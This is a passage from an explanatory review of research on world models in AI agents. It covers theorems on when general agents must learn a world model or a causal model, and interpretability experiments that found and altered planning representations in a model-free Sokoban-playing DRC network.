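The extension seems to cover agents with a small field of view, but it also applies when every state looks the same to the agent. There is no time limit, so after its first choice the agent can wander at random until it reaches the right place. It needs to know the relevant probability only to make that first choice, and it can achieve the goal without noticing. If the goals referred to what the agent observes rather than the true state, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be perfect without knowing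 anything about its surroundings. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if slow success were worth less than fast success, as it usually is for an animal.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no imperfect agent can meet the standard at every depth if it acts only on the current state and the goal. Roughly, this is because small weaknesses accumulate. If an agent is 99 per cent as good as possible at each of 100 sub-goals and these shortfalls multiply, it is only 37 per cent as good as possible over all of them. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which fixes the depth in advance, but it makes the theorem's assumption less realistic for very long goals.

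Lu and colleagues test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may know exactly what happens when it submits an order but have no idea what most other buttons do. Their method could confirm that it knows about submitting orders without requiring it to know about the other buttons. The method's error also shrinks faster as the goals get longer. But the published procedure checks the agent's estimate against the true probability, so whoever runs it must already know that probability.

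Coping with a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate *causal* model, one that represents what causes what. For example, to keep winning at Pong after the opponent's paddle stops, an agent has to know that points depend on where the ball goes.

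### Planning without a built-in model

A *model-free* agent is built without an explicit world model or a procedure for planning with one. The theorem implies that such an agent must still learn a world model if it becomes general enough. "Model-free" therefore describes how the agent was built and trained, but not necessarily what its network has learned.

DRC, the most successful network in the Sokoban comparison, is model-free but behaves in some ways like a planner. Guez and colleagues found that it solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute before its first move. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), this benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit then grew for hard puzzles but shrank for medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve those without the extra time.

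Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC network that had trained for 250 million steps. For each square of the board, they used a linear formula to predict from the network's activity the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate as the network did more rounds of computation, and it sometimes abandoned a route that was blocked.

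A prediction of this kind could still be a by-product of whatever controls the agent, so the researchers altered the activity. They designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

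| Layer altered | Agent took the longer path | Same, with random patterns | Agent pushed the box the longer way | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random patterns varied widely, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the agent was acting on these plans. This is much stronger evidence of planning than the ForageWorld study provides, because that study didn't alter the agents' internal activity.

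The theorem doesn't explain this result. The agent has only one kind of goal, and Sokoban violates one of the theorem's assumptions because a box pushed into a corner can't come back out. But the two findings complement each other. Richens and colleagues prove that sufficiently general agents must contain a model, whether or not they use it, and Bush and colleagues show that one narrow agent uses something like a plan.

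Sokoban also suits this kind of planning unusually well, because the agent receives an exact symbolic description of the board and its network has a place for every square. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a residual network without recurrence, and in a DRC agent that played a simple version of Pac-Man. They say it remains an open question whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.
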